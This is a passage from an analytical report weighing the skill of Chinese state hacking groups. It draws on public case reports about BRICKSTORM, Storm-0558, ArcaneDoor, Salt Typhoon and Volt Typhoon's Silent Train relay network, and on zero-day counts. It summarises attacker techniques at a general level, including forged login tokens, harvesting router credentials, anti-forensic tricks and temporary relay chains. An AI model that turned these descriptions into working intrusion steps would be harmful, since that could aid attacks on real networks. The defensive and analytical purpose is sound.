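UNC3886 is therefore very strong at finding or obtaining new flaws and at staying hidden. Its implants were excellent when no public tool would do the job, but often ordinary when a public tool was enough. By Buchanan's reasoning, its use of public rootkits is not evidence of weakness. The repeated password does show a weakness, although a small one.

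### The BRICKSTORM campaign

The BRICKSTORM intruders hid in similar places and left even fewer traces. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) describe break-ins that Mandiant had investigated since March 2025, mostly at American law firms, technology companies, software providers and outsourcing firms. They attribute the break-ins to UNC5221 and closely related clusters, all of which they suspect are Chinese. The intruders went unnoticed for an average of 393 days.

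The operators typically worked through one copy of BRICKSTORM and kept at least two more in reserve. They often moved from a network appliance to vCenter, VMware's control system for virtual computers, using valid passwords that they had probably captured on the way. In at least two cases they copied servers that held passwords or other secrets and took files from the copies without switching them on, so the security software on the copies never ran. In one logged case the copy existed for less than half an hour.

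Other attackers had copied servers this way before, so choosing the method showed good judgement more than invention. The group's tool for intercepting administrators' passwords was probably harder to build. Its installer made every change in the server's memory, avoiding the restart that such changes normally require and that somebody might have noticed.

The intruders' operational security was also very good. Yoder and colleagues found no malware sample or control-server domain used against more than one victim. Project Sauron's operators had shown the same discipline. At one company, the intruders installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the investigation had begun, set to stay silent until a date months later. They were evidently watching the defenders and hoped to outlast them.

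They also chose carefully what to steal, often targeting the email of particular people, including developers, system administrators and staff who worked on matters of interest to Beijing. In several cases they downloaded source code. Yoder and colleagues think such data could help the group find new zero-days, and that software providers could give it a route to their customers, but the investigators don't show that either has happened.

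The operators of the BRICKSTORM backdoor reportedly made few mistakes. They worked mainly between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 09:00 to 18:00 in China, but also in several other countries. In several cases they removed BRICKSTORM from a system but not from its backups, where Mandiant found it. Some of Mandiant's customers also found it by searching old backups.

Investigators mostly do not know how the intruders got in, because the victims often no longer had the relevant logs when the investigation began. The group used a zero-day in at least one case. The campaign is therefore much better evidence of skill at hiding than at finding new flaws.

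The victims made hiding easier, which makes the intruders' long stay less impressive, though not the backdoor itself. Companies often leave such appliances off their inventories and don't send the appliances' logs to the security team. Yoder and colleagues say an appliance's management address should contact the internet only for things like updates and crash reports, so a company that watched this traffic would have had a fair chance of noticing the intrusion. At one victim, the intruders used a password they had probably read in a script on the network.

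### The key to Microsoft's email

In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of the US Commerce Secretary, the US ambassador to China and many others. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the fullest public account. The board, a panel of officials and private experts that the US government set up in 2022, interviewed 20 organisations and experts, and Microsoft cooperated with the review.

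When someone logs in to a cloud service, its identity system issues a token, signed with a secret key, that the email system accepts as proof of who they are. Storm-0558 had one of these keys, which Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts, and could use it to forge tokens. A flaw in Microsoft's checks let the forged tokens open government mailboxes too. With the key and the flaw, the group could have read essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.

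The group used this access sparingly. Microsoft counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, where its victims included people preparing the Secretary of State's visit to Beijing. Microsoft thinks the group weighed the information it wanted against the risk of detection. Few intruders with access to almost everything would have been so selective, and this is among the best public evidence of how well a Chinese group can choose its targets.

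The operation also took expertise. American investigators rated the group as highly sophisticated, particularly in its knowledge of identity systems, which control who can log in. It had apparently been studying them for well over a decade. Google linked it to the 2009 intrusion at Google itself and to the 2011 theft of secret keys from RSA, a company whose devices generated login codes for tens of millions of people. In 2021 the group entered Microsoft's corporate network through an engineer whose device it had compromised before Microsoft bought the engineer's employer, and then looked for documents about identity systems.

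When the board finished its report, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained the key. The company had drawn up 46 hypotheses, one of which involved a quantum computer that could break its encryption. In September 2023 it said that the key had most probably ended up in a crash dump, a file that saves the contents of a system's memory when it fails, and that the intruders had reached the file through the engineer's account. Microsoft soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it left the statement uncorrected for about six months.

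This gap makes the group's skill hard to judge. Taking the key may have required an exceptional operation against one of Microsoft's most closely protected systems, or the intruders may have come across it somewhere it should not have been.

The hackers' use of the key depended heavily on Microsoft's failings. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. If it had done so on time, the key would have been useless in 2023, no matter how skilfully it was stolen. That year the company stopped replacing consumer keys, after the manual replacement process had contributed to a major outage. It also had no alarm for keys that were too old. Other large cloud companies had protections that could have blocked or detected the forged tokens. The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred".

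The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its security staff had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, which relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers with a more expensive licence. The alert had raised false alarms before, and this time too the activity could have passed for normal, but the staff investigated anyway. Microsoft then identified the other 21 organisations affected. CISA, the main American civilian cyber agency, later concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in that log. They therefore stayed hidden partly because so few victims had access to it.

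Storm-0558's operational security also fell well short of the standard in the BRICKSTORM campaign. Microsoft told the board that the group had previously used better covert networks, but that an earlier disruption had probably forced it to use servers that were easier to identify. One server belonged to an American hosting company, so the US government had a copy of its disk within a week of the first alert. The operators also kept trying the key after Microsoft had cancelled it. Nobody else was using the key by then, so each attempt helped Microsoft work out what the group had accessed.

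### The Cisco firewalls

Cisco Talos (2024), the research arm of the network-equipment maker Cisco, learned of the fourth intrusion from a customer who was concerned about a Cisco firewall. Talos investigated for several months with help from outside intelligence partners and found more victims, all of them government networks. The group behind the intrusions was new to Cisco, which named it UAT4356 and the campaign ArcaneDoor.

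The group used two implants together. One carried out commands and existed only in the firewall's memory, and the other survived restarts and software upgrades. To hinder investigators, the group sometimes switched off the firewall's logging while working. They also made the firewall restart if anyone tried to copy its memory for analysis, which erased the first implant. Cisco Talos concluded that the group understood both the firewall and how Cisco's staff check one for tampering.

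The group had been developing and testing these tools since at least July 2023, several months before most of the attacks. It exploited two flaws that Cisco did not yet know about, but neither explained how it first got in, and Cisco could not determine how it had. The investigators found one weakness in its operational security. Some of its servers posed as Cisco firewalls but shared a recognisable pattern in their security certificates, so finding one made it easier to find others.

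The group continued its attacks after it was exposed. In September 2025 Cisco disclosed three more flaws in connection with new attacks, which it attributed with high confidence to the same group. Infosecurity Magazine's *ArcaneDoor Threat Actor Resurfaces in Continued Attacks Against Cisco Firewalls* describes that operation as another attempt to plant malware on the devices. In 2026 Cisco Talos reported that the group was using two of those flaws, which Cisco had already fixed, to install a new custom backdoor called FIRESTARTER on devices that had not been updated.

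If this group is Chinese, its campaign is among the best evidence of Chinese skill in building implants and staying hidden. But Cisco Talos named no country. It inferred that a state was behind the attacks from the choice of victims, the quality of the tools and the use of several new flaws together. Those features would fit several governments, including some Western ones. It would also be circular to attribute the campaign to China because it looks like the work of a first-rate service, and then cite it as evidence that China has one. The campaign should count for much less than the other three until there is better evidence of its origin.

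### Luck, precautions and neglect

Carmakal told Congress that many organisations that hire Mandiant over a Chinese intrusion first "stumble upon" odd network activity. His team then often finds that the break-in began months or years earlier. Mandiant also discovers some victims while investigating others, and has to inform them that they were breached.

Both luck and preparation helped expose the Fortinet and Microsoft intrusions. The Fortinet customer had set its firewalls to a strict government mode, without which the altered firewalls could have started up with the backdoor in place. The State Department had paid for a detailed log and written an alert to use it. A less careful organisation would probably have missed the same intruders. Getting caught is therefore poor evidence that a team is careless, since an equally skilled team may have escaped notice only because its victim had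 weaker monitoring.

Success is also an imperfect measure of skill, because the victims' failings helped the intruders to different degrees. Building the implants for Fortinet, VMware and Cisco devices required rare knowledge of closed products, and ordinary owners could have done little to stop anyone from acquiring it. A wider range of hackers can exploit new flaws in such products. Mandiant notes that FIN11, a criminal group, used a zero-day in a file-transfer program to steal data for extortion in 2023, and that the GRU hackers known as Sandworm relied on compromised edge devices during the war in Ukraine. Breaking in through the edge of a network is therefore not unique to Chinese hackers, and it does not by itself prove that a service is first-rate.

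The Microsoft intrusion depended more than the others on its victim's failings. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that Russia's SVR got into the email of Microsoft's senior staff in a separate intrusion, which the company disclosed in January 2024. The two operations used different weaknesses, but they suggest that more than one foreign service could defeat Microsoft's defences at the time. Storm-0558 showed its skill by recognising the importance of a signing key and using it with restraint, but Microsoft was responsible for the key's enormous reach.

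### How many skilled teams?

A good case report can prove that at least one team is capable of a particular operation, and later evidence of carelessness elsewhere doesn't weaken that proof. For example, even if a contractor in Chengdu proved incompetent, the malware that UNC3886 hid in VMware's hypervisors would still show that someone had the skill to write it.

Counting the teams is much harder. Mandiant has moderate confidence that UNC5325, another cluster that attacks network appliances, is associated with UNC3886, because the two have used similar methods and overlapping code. The two clusters might be colleagues, customers of the same supplier, or one team under two labels. Carmakal told Congress that separate Chinese groups share zero-day exploits and the knowledge of how to use them. As with the Exchange flaws in 2021, a few excellent developers could be making many ordinary operators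 look more skilled than they are.

Some evidence suggests that the talent is not confined to one place. Mandiant describes a Chinese cluster called UNC4841 that attacked email security devices made by Barracuda. Its implant could hide in the configuration backups that owners saved, which took close knowledge of yet another manufacturer's product. When Barracuda told customers to replace the devices, the few who loaded a contaminated backup onto a new device infected that one too. Mandiant suspects the group had anticipated the replacement.

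Storm-0558 specialises in login systems rather than appliances, and Microsoft has high confidence that it is a distinct group. China therefore seems to have at least two separate centres of advanced skill, and probably more, but these reports don't contain enough evidence to determine how many.

Published cases cover only the operations that were discovered, and China's most careful work may have gone unnoticed. Investigators also choose which cases to write up at length, and they are less likely to choose a routine break-in with a stolen password. The published cases may therefore understate the skill of the best Chinese teams and overstate that of the ordinary ones.

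The discovered operations are also only partly understood. Investigators could not establish how Storm-0558 obtained its key, how most of the BRICKSTORM intruders got in, or how the Cisco intruders first reached the firewalls in 2024. Each unexplained step could have been the most skilful part of the operation or the easiest.

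## Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, where ordinary methods had large effects

The Chinese campaigns that most alarmed Western governments were not the most technically difficult. Salt Typhoon spied on telephone companies, and Volt Typhoon entered the networks of American utilities and transport operators, apparently to prepare for a conflict. Until recently, most descriptions of both campaigns emphasised the hackers' use of publicly known flaws, stolen passwords and the victims' own tools, so the campaigns are a good test of how far success is evidence of skill. Research in October 2026 showed that Volt Typhoon had also been using much more difficult methods.

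### What Salt Typhoon did inside the routers

Salt Typhoon's operators mainly targeted routers, the machines that pass traffic between networks. The most detailed public account of their methods is NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide to Feed Global Espionage* (2025), an advisory that American agencies published that August with services from twelve other countries. It draws on investigations up to July 2025, according to CISA (2025). The agencies avoid the name Salt Typhoon and say only that the activity "partially overlaps" with what security firms call by that name.

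The operators had been active since at least 2021 and got in through known flaws in Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks products, including a Cisco flaw from 2018. The agencies had seen no zero-days. Some routers had "cisco" as both username and password, and many used the well-known words "public" or "private" to control access to remote management.

The operators tried to move from one router to others by capturing administrators' passwords. Large networks often have a central server that checks the login of anyone who wants to change a router's settings. The operators recorded the traffic going to that server, using a function that Cisco builds into its routers. This traffic is encrypted with a secret that is also stored on the router, and at least one router stored it in a form that is easy to reverse. Anyone who had both the recording and the secret could decrypt the logins later.

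The hackers then collected the traffic of particular customers of the telephone or internet company. In some cases they made a router copy everything passing through it and send the copy through a tunnel to another machine. They also moved between companies over the private links that providers use to exchange traffic, which often have few restrictions. To hide the theft, they sent data out through busy points in the network, where a little more traffic would not stand out.

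The operators made some effort to stay hidden. They cleared or disabled logs, and ran tools inside a small Linux environment that some Cisco devices offer and few owners monitor. They often broke into mail servers or administrators' accounts to see whether anyone had noticed them. The agencies therefore advise victims to find every way in before closing any.

All of this required people who understood large networks, but most of it used functions that a competent network engineer would know. The operators also repeatedly gave their recordings names such as "mycap" and opened remote access on ports that followed a recognisable numbering pattern, so NSA could tell defenders what to search for. In one intrusion they ran a command that set a program's permissions to their default values, and the agencies couldn't work out why. The operators may have been following a checklist.

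### What officials added

The advisory is much less dramatic than the press coverage that followed it. It places victims in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and "other areas globally". The larger claims, of more than 80 countries and data on nearly every American, come from officials who spoke to The New York Times. The newspaper also reported that the hackers had entered more than half a dozen American telecoms companies, and that their targets included phones used by Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the hackers could listen to calls and read unencrypted text messages.

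Silent Push's *Salt Typhoon and UNC4841*, by a security firm that tracks the group's web addresses, adds that it obtained metadata on more than a million American mobile users. (Metadata records who contacted whom, and when, but not what they said.)

The advisory's technical sections don't describe this eavesdropping on politicians. The officials and Warner had access to classified evidence, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but they didn't explain in their statements how the hackers did it. Intercepting a candidate's calls might have required rare knowledge of telephone switches, or only the password of an employee who ran the system for police wiretaps, which the hackers had reached. Although the eavesdropping is the most impressive part of the campaign, it is therefore the least useful to outsiders trying to judge the hackers' skill.

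### How long the access lasted

After the campaign became public, AT&T and Verizon said their networks were secure, and Lumen, another large American carrier, said an independent forensic analysis had confirmed that the hackers were gone, according to Security Affairs. Shah's doubt that they have gone is still reasonable, because a company can confirm that it has closed the access it knows about much more easily than it can rule out a changed setting on one of thousands of routers.

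The group also had victims outside the telephone industry. SC Media's *China-linked Salt Typhoon infiltrated state National Guard network* reports that it spent nearly a year in the network of a state's Army National Guard. Later disclosures included a breach of congressional staff email, reported in January 2026, and breaches of organisations in Norway. The Indian Express' *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* mentions the compromise of House committee networks but attributes it only to "Chinese-linked hackers". These cases suggest that publicity did not stop the campaign, although a breach disclosed in 2026 may have begun earlier. The cases add little evidence about the hackers' skill without an account of how they got in.

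### Volt Typhoon's presence in infrastructure

Volt Typhoon became public in May 2023. Since mid-2021 it had been breaking into organisations on the US mainland and on Guam, an American island territory with large military bases. Microsoft judged at the time, with medium confidence, that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis (Bamber and Shelley, *Major Cyber Incident*, 2026).

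American agencies were more certain by February 2024. Their joint advisory with allies, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, confirmed intrusions at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The agencies thought the choice of victims did not fit ordinary espionage well, since a small water company has few secrets. They concluded with high confidence that the hackers wanted to be able to move from office computers to the systems that control physical machinery.

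The intrusions the agencies had confirmed were in the office networks. The group would need further skills to get from there to a pump or a substation and make it fail at a chosen moment, and there is no public evidence that it has used them.

The methods known at the time were simple. The group got in through devices at the network's edge, then logged in with valid accounts and used tools already on the system, leaving little malware for antivirus software to detect. CISA told organisations to start by installing updates, adopting phishing-resistant logins, keeping logs and replacing equipment no longer supported by its maker. Most security advice starts with similar steps, and an organisation that had followed them would have been considerably harder to break into.

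Volt Typhoon hid the origin of its traffic by routing it through the KV-botnet, a network of hijacked home and office routers that several Chinese groups used. Lumen's *KV-botnet* reports that after the company exposed the network in December 2023, a part used to scan potential targets was inactive for about fifteen days. The FBI disrupted the botnet that same month and announced the operation in January 2024.

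In July 2025 senior NSA and FBI officials said that Volt Typhoon had "really failed" to persist in American networks, SC Media reported. That may have been true of the footholds they knew of, but the group had already replaced the botnet and was using the new one to enter other networks.

### The "Silent Train" findings of October 2026

Black Lotus Labs, Lumen's research team, published its account of the replacement on 28 October 2026 and called it Silent Train. Lumen carries a large share of internet traffic, so its researchers can see connections that neither the victim nor the owner of a hijacked router would notice. Salt Typhoon, the other Chinese campaign, had broken into Lumen itself.

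The group began building Silent Train before the FBI operation and relied on it more afterwards. It was more a routine for making temporary networks than a network itself. According to Clubic's *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés*, a session started from a rented server outside the United States, passed through hijacked devices in other countries, and exited through one in the United States, so it looked like a local connection to the victim. The operators installed a temporary remote-login service and its keys on each device, then removed everything when they had finished.

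In Kapko's *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (2026), lead researcher Michael Horka said that Volt Typhoon could build a new chain of relays in under two minutes and that sessions lasted about four hours on average. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) reports that as many as six devices separated the operator from the victim. The group scouted from other infrastructure and reserved Silent Train for breaking in, stealing passwords and data, and returning to victims. Each session usually targeted one to five organisations.

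The individual parts of this system were ordinary. The operators took over home routers through administration pages the owners had left open to the internet, and the tunnelling tools they added later were free and public. The way they organised the devices was unusual. They used more than 27 classes of device and reserved some for particular positions in the chain. Modems from the Brazilian maker Intelbras served only as relays, for example, while certain Netgear routers and Fortinet firewalls served as American exits. Horka compared this to "an organized inventory of capabilities".

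Silent Train's design also addressed an earlier failure. The FBI could disrupt the KV-botnet because it was a standing network with infected devices to clean. Raptor Train, another Chinese network, infected more than 200,000 devices, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). Silent Train left almost nothing to seize between sessions. A group needs money and staff to replace a lost tool within weeks. To remove the weakness that made the loss possible, it also needs people who study its failures, which is closer to what one would expect of a first-rate service.

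### Zero-days in the systems that manage networks

The findings also weaken the idea that Volt Typhoon depended on simple methods. Four confirmed zero-day campaigns ran through Silent Train, with a possible fifth. They exploited products from Versa, N-able, Cisco and VeloCloud that let a company manage many computers or network connections from one place. An attacker who controls such a product can reach everything it manages without moving from machine to machine, which is slow and easy to detect.

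In 2024 Lumen attributed the Versa attacks to Volt Typhoon with moderate confidence. It found four American victims and one outside the United States, the earliest from June of that year. The hackers installed a small program that ran in the server's memory and stole administrators' passwords. To get in, they needed the victim to have left open a management port meant only for pairing two servers, so exploiting even this new flaw depended on poor configuration.

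The malware used against Cisco's product was more advanced. Cisco Talos' *Inside KeyDrift* (2026) describes how it inserted itself into a legitimate program on the device that controls a company's links between offices. From there it could read control messages after the device had decrypted them, and pick out the encryption keys for a list of chosen sites. An intruder who had also copied the traffic between those sites might be able to use the keys to read it. The known targets worked in satellites, aerospace, defence and policy research.

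KeyDrift would be strong evidence of Volt Typhoon's skill in building implants, but it is not certain that the group wrote it. Cisco attributes it to a cluster called UAT-11473, whose infrastructure "overlaps considerably" with Silent Train, but does not say that the two are the same. Earlier in 2026, Cisco had attributed attacks on the same flaw to a different cluster, UAT-8616. Computer Weekly's *Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN users targeted in series of cyber attacks* described those attacks as apparently indiscriminate, which is unlike Silent Train. Several groups may have had the exploit, as with the Exchange flaws in 2021. Volt Typhoon evidently has access to new flaws, but it is unknown whether it finds them itself.

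### How Lumen found it

In *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026), Horka says the search often felt like "a wild goose chase". His team followed one lead after another until it found a traffic pattern that recurred even though the devices changed. It could then write a signature, a rule that recognises the same pattern elsewhere. Over about three years, this work led Lumen to notify hundreds of victims.

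Neither Horka's interviews nor the press accounts mention the kind of blunder that exposed APT1, such as an operator logging in to a personal account. The group's weakness seems to have been repetition. A team that assembles a chain in two minutes must have a standard procedure, probably an automated one, which would tend to leave the same traces each time. The fixed roles of the devices may also have helped the researchers. From early 2025 the group also kept using hijacked business equipment for one to three months instead of replacing it after each session, which gave defenders longer to find it.

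Most Chinese groups make much worse mistakes than this. Security firms exposed LapDogs, another Chinese relay network, in 2025 and again in July 2026. Its operators had new servers running within a month of the old ones going offline, but they had learned very little from being exposed. Two researchers at Dakota State University soon found the new servers by searching for a file name used on an earlier one. Help Net Security's *Twice-exposed Chinese proxy network resurfaces and leaves familiar clues behind* (2026) adds that the operators had kept the same unusual port numbers and left tools in folders that anyone could browse.

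Still, Lumen first saw Silent Train in late 2023, according to The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026), so a private company could follow at least some of the traffic for most of the network's life. The group was hiding mainly from its victims, and apparently either did not realise how much a carrier could see or could not avoid being seen. However, Horka warned that his findings are not a "complete census" of what Volt Typhoon did. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who say that Energy Department facilities and utilities were also affected.

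### Does success by simple means count as skill?

People who consider these campaigns proof of top-rank ability cite their size, but also that the hackers chose targets that give access to many others, stayed for years, understood the systems they had entered, and survived exposure. Sceptics reply that almost anyone could have broken into a network with "cisco" as its password. Salt Typhoon used old flaws, and much of the advice to Volt Typhoon's victims was basic maintenance.

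These readings differ on what the hackers would have done if the victims had maintained their networks properly. Updates and decent passwords would have blocked the Salt Typhoon entries that investigators documented. Its operators might then have used better methods. Buchanan's argument that capable services use the simplest method that works is consistent with this possibility, but it isn't evidence that the operators had better methods.

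Salt Typhoon may still have used a zero-day. The agencies call the question of how the hackers first got in "a critical information gap", so they may have missed one. Silent Push also found that Salt Typhoon shares some infrastructure with UNC4841, the cluster whose implant survived the replacement of Barracuda's email devices. If the two are one team, Salt Typhoon has better tools than the advisory shows. But Chinese groups share infrastructure so often that the overlap is weak evidence.

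Buchanan was right about Volt Typhoon. Someone who had seen only its early intrusions could reasonably have called it a patient group of moderate technical ability. By 2024 it was using zero-days, an ability it may have had all along or developed after its exposure. Better network maintenance would have made its work harder but would not have reliably kept it out. Blocking internet access to management pages, which Lumen's researchers recommend, would probably have stopped more of the attacks than installing updates promptly.

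The choice of targets is stronger evidence of skill than sceptics usually admit. A telephone company's routers carry the communications of everyone a spy might care about, and a technology supplier has access to its customers' systems. Recognising this and organising years of work around it takes skill, though the credit belongs as much to the people who plan the operations as to the hackers who carry them out. Long access is weaker evidence, as it was with APT1, because many of Salt Typhoon's victims monitored their routers poorly.

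On the six measures, the campaigns come out quite differently:

| Measure | Salt Typhoon | Volt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|
| New flaws | Weak on the evidence so far: investigators saw only published flaws | Strong since 2024: four confirmed zero-day campaigns, though perhaps with flaws found by others |
| Implants | Little to judge, because the operators mostly used the routers' own functions | Good, and excellent if KeyDrift is theirs |
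| Staying hidden | Good, with much help from poor monitoring | Very good inside victims' networks |
| Operational security | Fair: relays that investigators could not match to a known network, but repeated names and port numbers | Very good, though Lumen could follow a recurring pattern |
| Targets and use of data | Very good choice of targets; officials' accounts suggest that it used the data well | Very good choice of targets; its ability to cause damage is untested |
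| Consistency | Mixed: sound network engineering alongside careless habits | High in Silent Train, which followed the same routine for years |

Salt Typhoon is the clearest example of an operation that succeeded without being technically difficult. It scores worst on the use of new flaws, yet it may have produced more intelligence than any of the technically superior operations, including UNC3886's work inside VMware's hypervisors. An intelligence chief would probably prefer Salt Typhoon's results to a brilliant implant on one defence company's firewall. But the implant and Silent Train are better evidence for judging whether Chinese operators are as skilled as the NSA's.

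## Counts of zero-day exploits and time undetected

Studying individual intrusions shows what particular teams can do, but it is a slow way to compare countries. Officials and journalists therefore often cite how many zero-days a country's hackers used in a year and how long intruders stayed before anyone noticed them. China scores high on both measures, but like the case reports, they cover only discovered operations.

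### Google's figures for 2025

The best-known count, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) from Google's threat intelligence group, found that attackers exploited 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Google could link 42 of the 90 to a type of attacker, and attributed at least 10 to Chinese espionage groups, twice as many as in 2024 and more than to any other state.

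Google had attributed 12 zero-days to Chinese groups in 2023, so the doubling is less dramatic than it sounds. With numbers this small, one busy team or one thorough investigation can change a country's total considerably.

Google firmly attributed seven zero-days to China and marked three more as "likely" Chinese, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states*. Google's researchers combined the two groups in their text, for a total of ten, while some journalists counted only the firm cases. Techzine's *China and spyware companies dominate zero day attacks*, for example, credits China with seven. The other totals vary for the same reason.

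| Users of the zero-days | Firm attributions | Including "likely" ones |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial spyware vendors | 15 | 18 |
| State espionage groups | 12 | 15 |
| China's share of the state total | 7 | 10 |
| All other states together (by subtraction) | 5 | 5 |

The last row includes Russia's share. Decipher's *Google* (2026) names Russia and the United Arab Emirates among the other states, so Russia can have had at most four of the five zero-days in that row. Google's researchers don't mention an American or European service in their text, and neither does The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. Western services could have had up to three of the five, but may well have had none.

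Some Russian use of zero-days may also be counted under another category. Google attributed nine zero-days to criminals, including one in the file-compression program WinRAR. A group that overlaps with the Russian gang Evil Corp used it, and so, apparently, did another Russian group that both steals money and spies. The Russian total depends on how analysts classify such cases.

In 2025, Google also attributed more zero-days to commercial spyware vendors than to states' own espionage groups for the first time. These companies, such as NSO Group and Intellexa, sell governments the exploit, the spyware and the means of getting the data out. One of the Google researchers told The Record that most of the vendors they track "primarily sell to nation-states". When a government buys an exploit this way, Google attributes it to the vendor, so the count does not show which government used it.

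China has ranked first among states before. Mandiant found that Chinese groups exploited more zero-days between 2012 and 2021 than any other country's, and that period includes some of APT1's careless break-ins. The number of zero-days doesn't measure a service's overall quality. If it did, China would have had the world's best hackers for over a decade, which few people believe.

### How a zero-day gets counted

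A flaw enters Google's count only after somebody notices an intrusion, works out that the intruder used an unknown flaw, and tells the product's maker, who then fixes the flaw and discloses it. Google combines its own investigations with outside reports that it considers reliable. Every flaw in the 2025 count has a fix, so the count excludes any zero-day that a service was still using in secret at the end of the year.

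To attribute an exploit to a country, investigators must also recognise the attacker. For 48 of the 90 flaws, they could not identify even the type of attacker. Chinese groups probably exploited some of those 48, and services that hide better may have exploited others.

Detection also varies by product. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in edge devices but think the real number was higher, because attacks on these devices are hard to detect. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the total, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Browsers have become harder to break into, but Charrier and colleagues think attackers have also become better at hiding browser attacks.

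Each flaw counts once, so an attack that needs three flaws adds more to the total than a single flaw that lets an intruder into thousands of companies. The count of mobile zero-days rose from 9 to 15 in 2025 partly because attackers chained more flaws together and partly because researchers recovered more of each chain.

Trends can also differ between firms. Google's total rose by about 15% between 2024 and 2025. CrowdStrike recorded a 42% rise in zero-day exploitation over the same period, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*. The firms have different customers and may define an exploited zero-day differently.

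### How detection can distort a ranking

Differences in detection rates can distort published counts of zero-days. Suppose Service A uses 40 zero-days in a year and investigators detect a quarter of them, while Service B uses 20 and investigators detect one in twenty. The published counts would be 10 for A and 1 for B, so A would appear ten times as active when it was only twice as active.

The table exaggerates A's lead but still puts the services in the right order. The order would be wrong only if investigators detected B's zero-days at more than twice the rate of A's. If they still found a quarter of A's but 60% of B's, for example, the table would show 10 for A and 12 for B.

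Readers of a real table have a harder problem, because they know the published numbers but not the detection rates. Suppose the table shows 10 for A and 1 for B, and that investigators really did find a quarter of A's, so that A used 40. B's true number then depends on how well it hides:

| Share of B's zero-days detected | B's true number | Service that used more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | A |
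| 1 in 20 | 20 | A |
| 1 in 40 | 40 | Neither |
| 1 in 50 | 50 | B |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | B |

If country A's published count of zero-days is ten times country B's, B actually used more only if its zero-days were less than a tenth as likely to be found as A's. By the same calculation, if Google's data contain 10 Chinese zero-days and four Russian ones, Russia actually used more only if investigators were over two and a half times as likely to find a Chinese zero-day as a Russian one. If the data contain just one Russian zero-day, they would have to be over ten times as likely.

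If each of B's 20 zero-days has a 5% chance of being detected in a given year, independent of the others, B's published count will be zero by chance in about 36% of years. A Western service could therefore be missing from Google's data and still have a large stock of exploits that it uses regularly.

Nobody outside the services knows the real detection rates, but the rate is probably much higher for Chinese operations than for American ones, because Western investigators see far more of China's operations than of the NSA's. Chinese investigators would be more likely than Western ones to find an American zero-day in a Chinese ministry, and they may prefer not to disclose it.

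Russian and Chinese services attack many of the same Western organisations, so the same investigators have a fair chance of finding attacks by both. China's lead over Russia in the number of zero-days is therefore probably real, although its size is uncertain. China's lead over the United States could easily be an illusion.

### Where Chinese exploits come from

The count also does not show whether the hackers who used a zero-day found it themselves. Chinese groups can draw on an unusually large supply of zero-days. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told Cybersecurity Dive that China has "a significant zero-day development ecosystem that includes industry, academia, and government".

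Part of this supply comes from regulation. Since September 2021, companies that make software or network equipment have had to report flaws in their products to China's industry ministry within two days of learning about them. A fix usually takes longer, so the state can know about a flaw while every customer is still exposed. Outsiders can't easily tell how often hackers receive flaws this way, because an intruder who learned of a flaw from a government database leaves the same traces as one who discovered it.

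The Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest that began in Chengdu in 2018, offers another route. Contestants win prizes for breaking into widely used products such as phones and browsers. Spies can use a working exploit from the contest until the maker fixes the flaw, and the state can see which researchers are worth approaching. The MSS has learned similar things for much longer through the technical centre that Kozy described.

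Private firms find flaws for both the Chinese and American governments, but the two governments buy them very differently. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) compares the two markets for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. American agencies mostly buy through large defence contractors and insist on exploits that are accurate, trustworthy and very stealthy. Middlemen with government connections raise the price. Sellers can have a large contract one year and nothing the next. The agencies also depend heavily on foreign talent.

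She found that the Chinese state uses many smaller buyers, signs contracts faster and often pays companies to carry out the operations as well. Chinese groups also keep using an exploit after the flaw becomes public, against victims who haven't installed the fix. She thinks China's domestic supply "dwarfs" America's. She also says that since 2016 China has drawn in exploits from the rest of East Asia, partly to keep them from the United States.

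DeSombre Bernsen wants Washington to spend more on exploits and simplify how it buys them. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) reports that her interviewees included senior figures in the offensive hacking business, who would gain from such a change. That is a reason for some caution about how far behind she thinks the United States is. But the contrast she draws between American and Chinese buying habits is believable, since she criticises the American preference for expensive, stealthy exploits.

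If she is right about those habits, they affect the published counts. A service that pays for stealth and uses each exploit sparingly will have a lower detection rate than one that passes exploits around and keeps using them after disclosure. The American market would then produce something like Service B, and the Chinese market something like Service A, but her report gives no detection rates and does not show that the American service uses fewer zero-days.

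She also warns that governments can almost never be sure an exploit is theirs alone. Researchers often find the same flaw independently, and a broker may sell some of the same exploits to several customers. The first country publicly seen using a zero-day may not have been the first to have it.

### Passing exploits between groups

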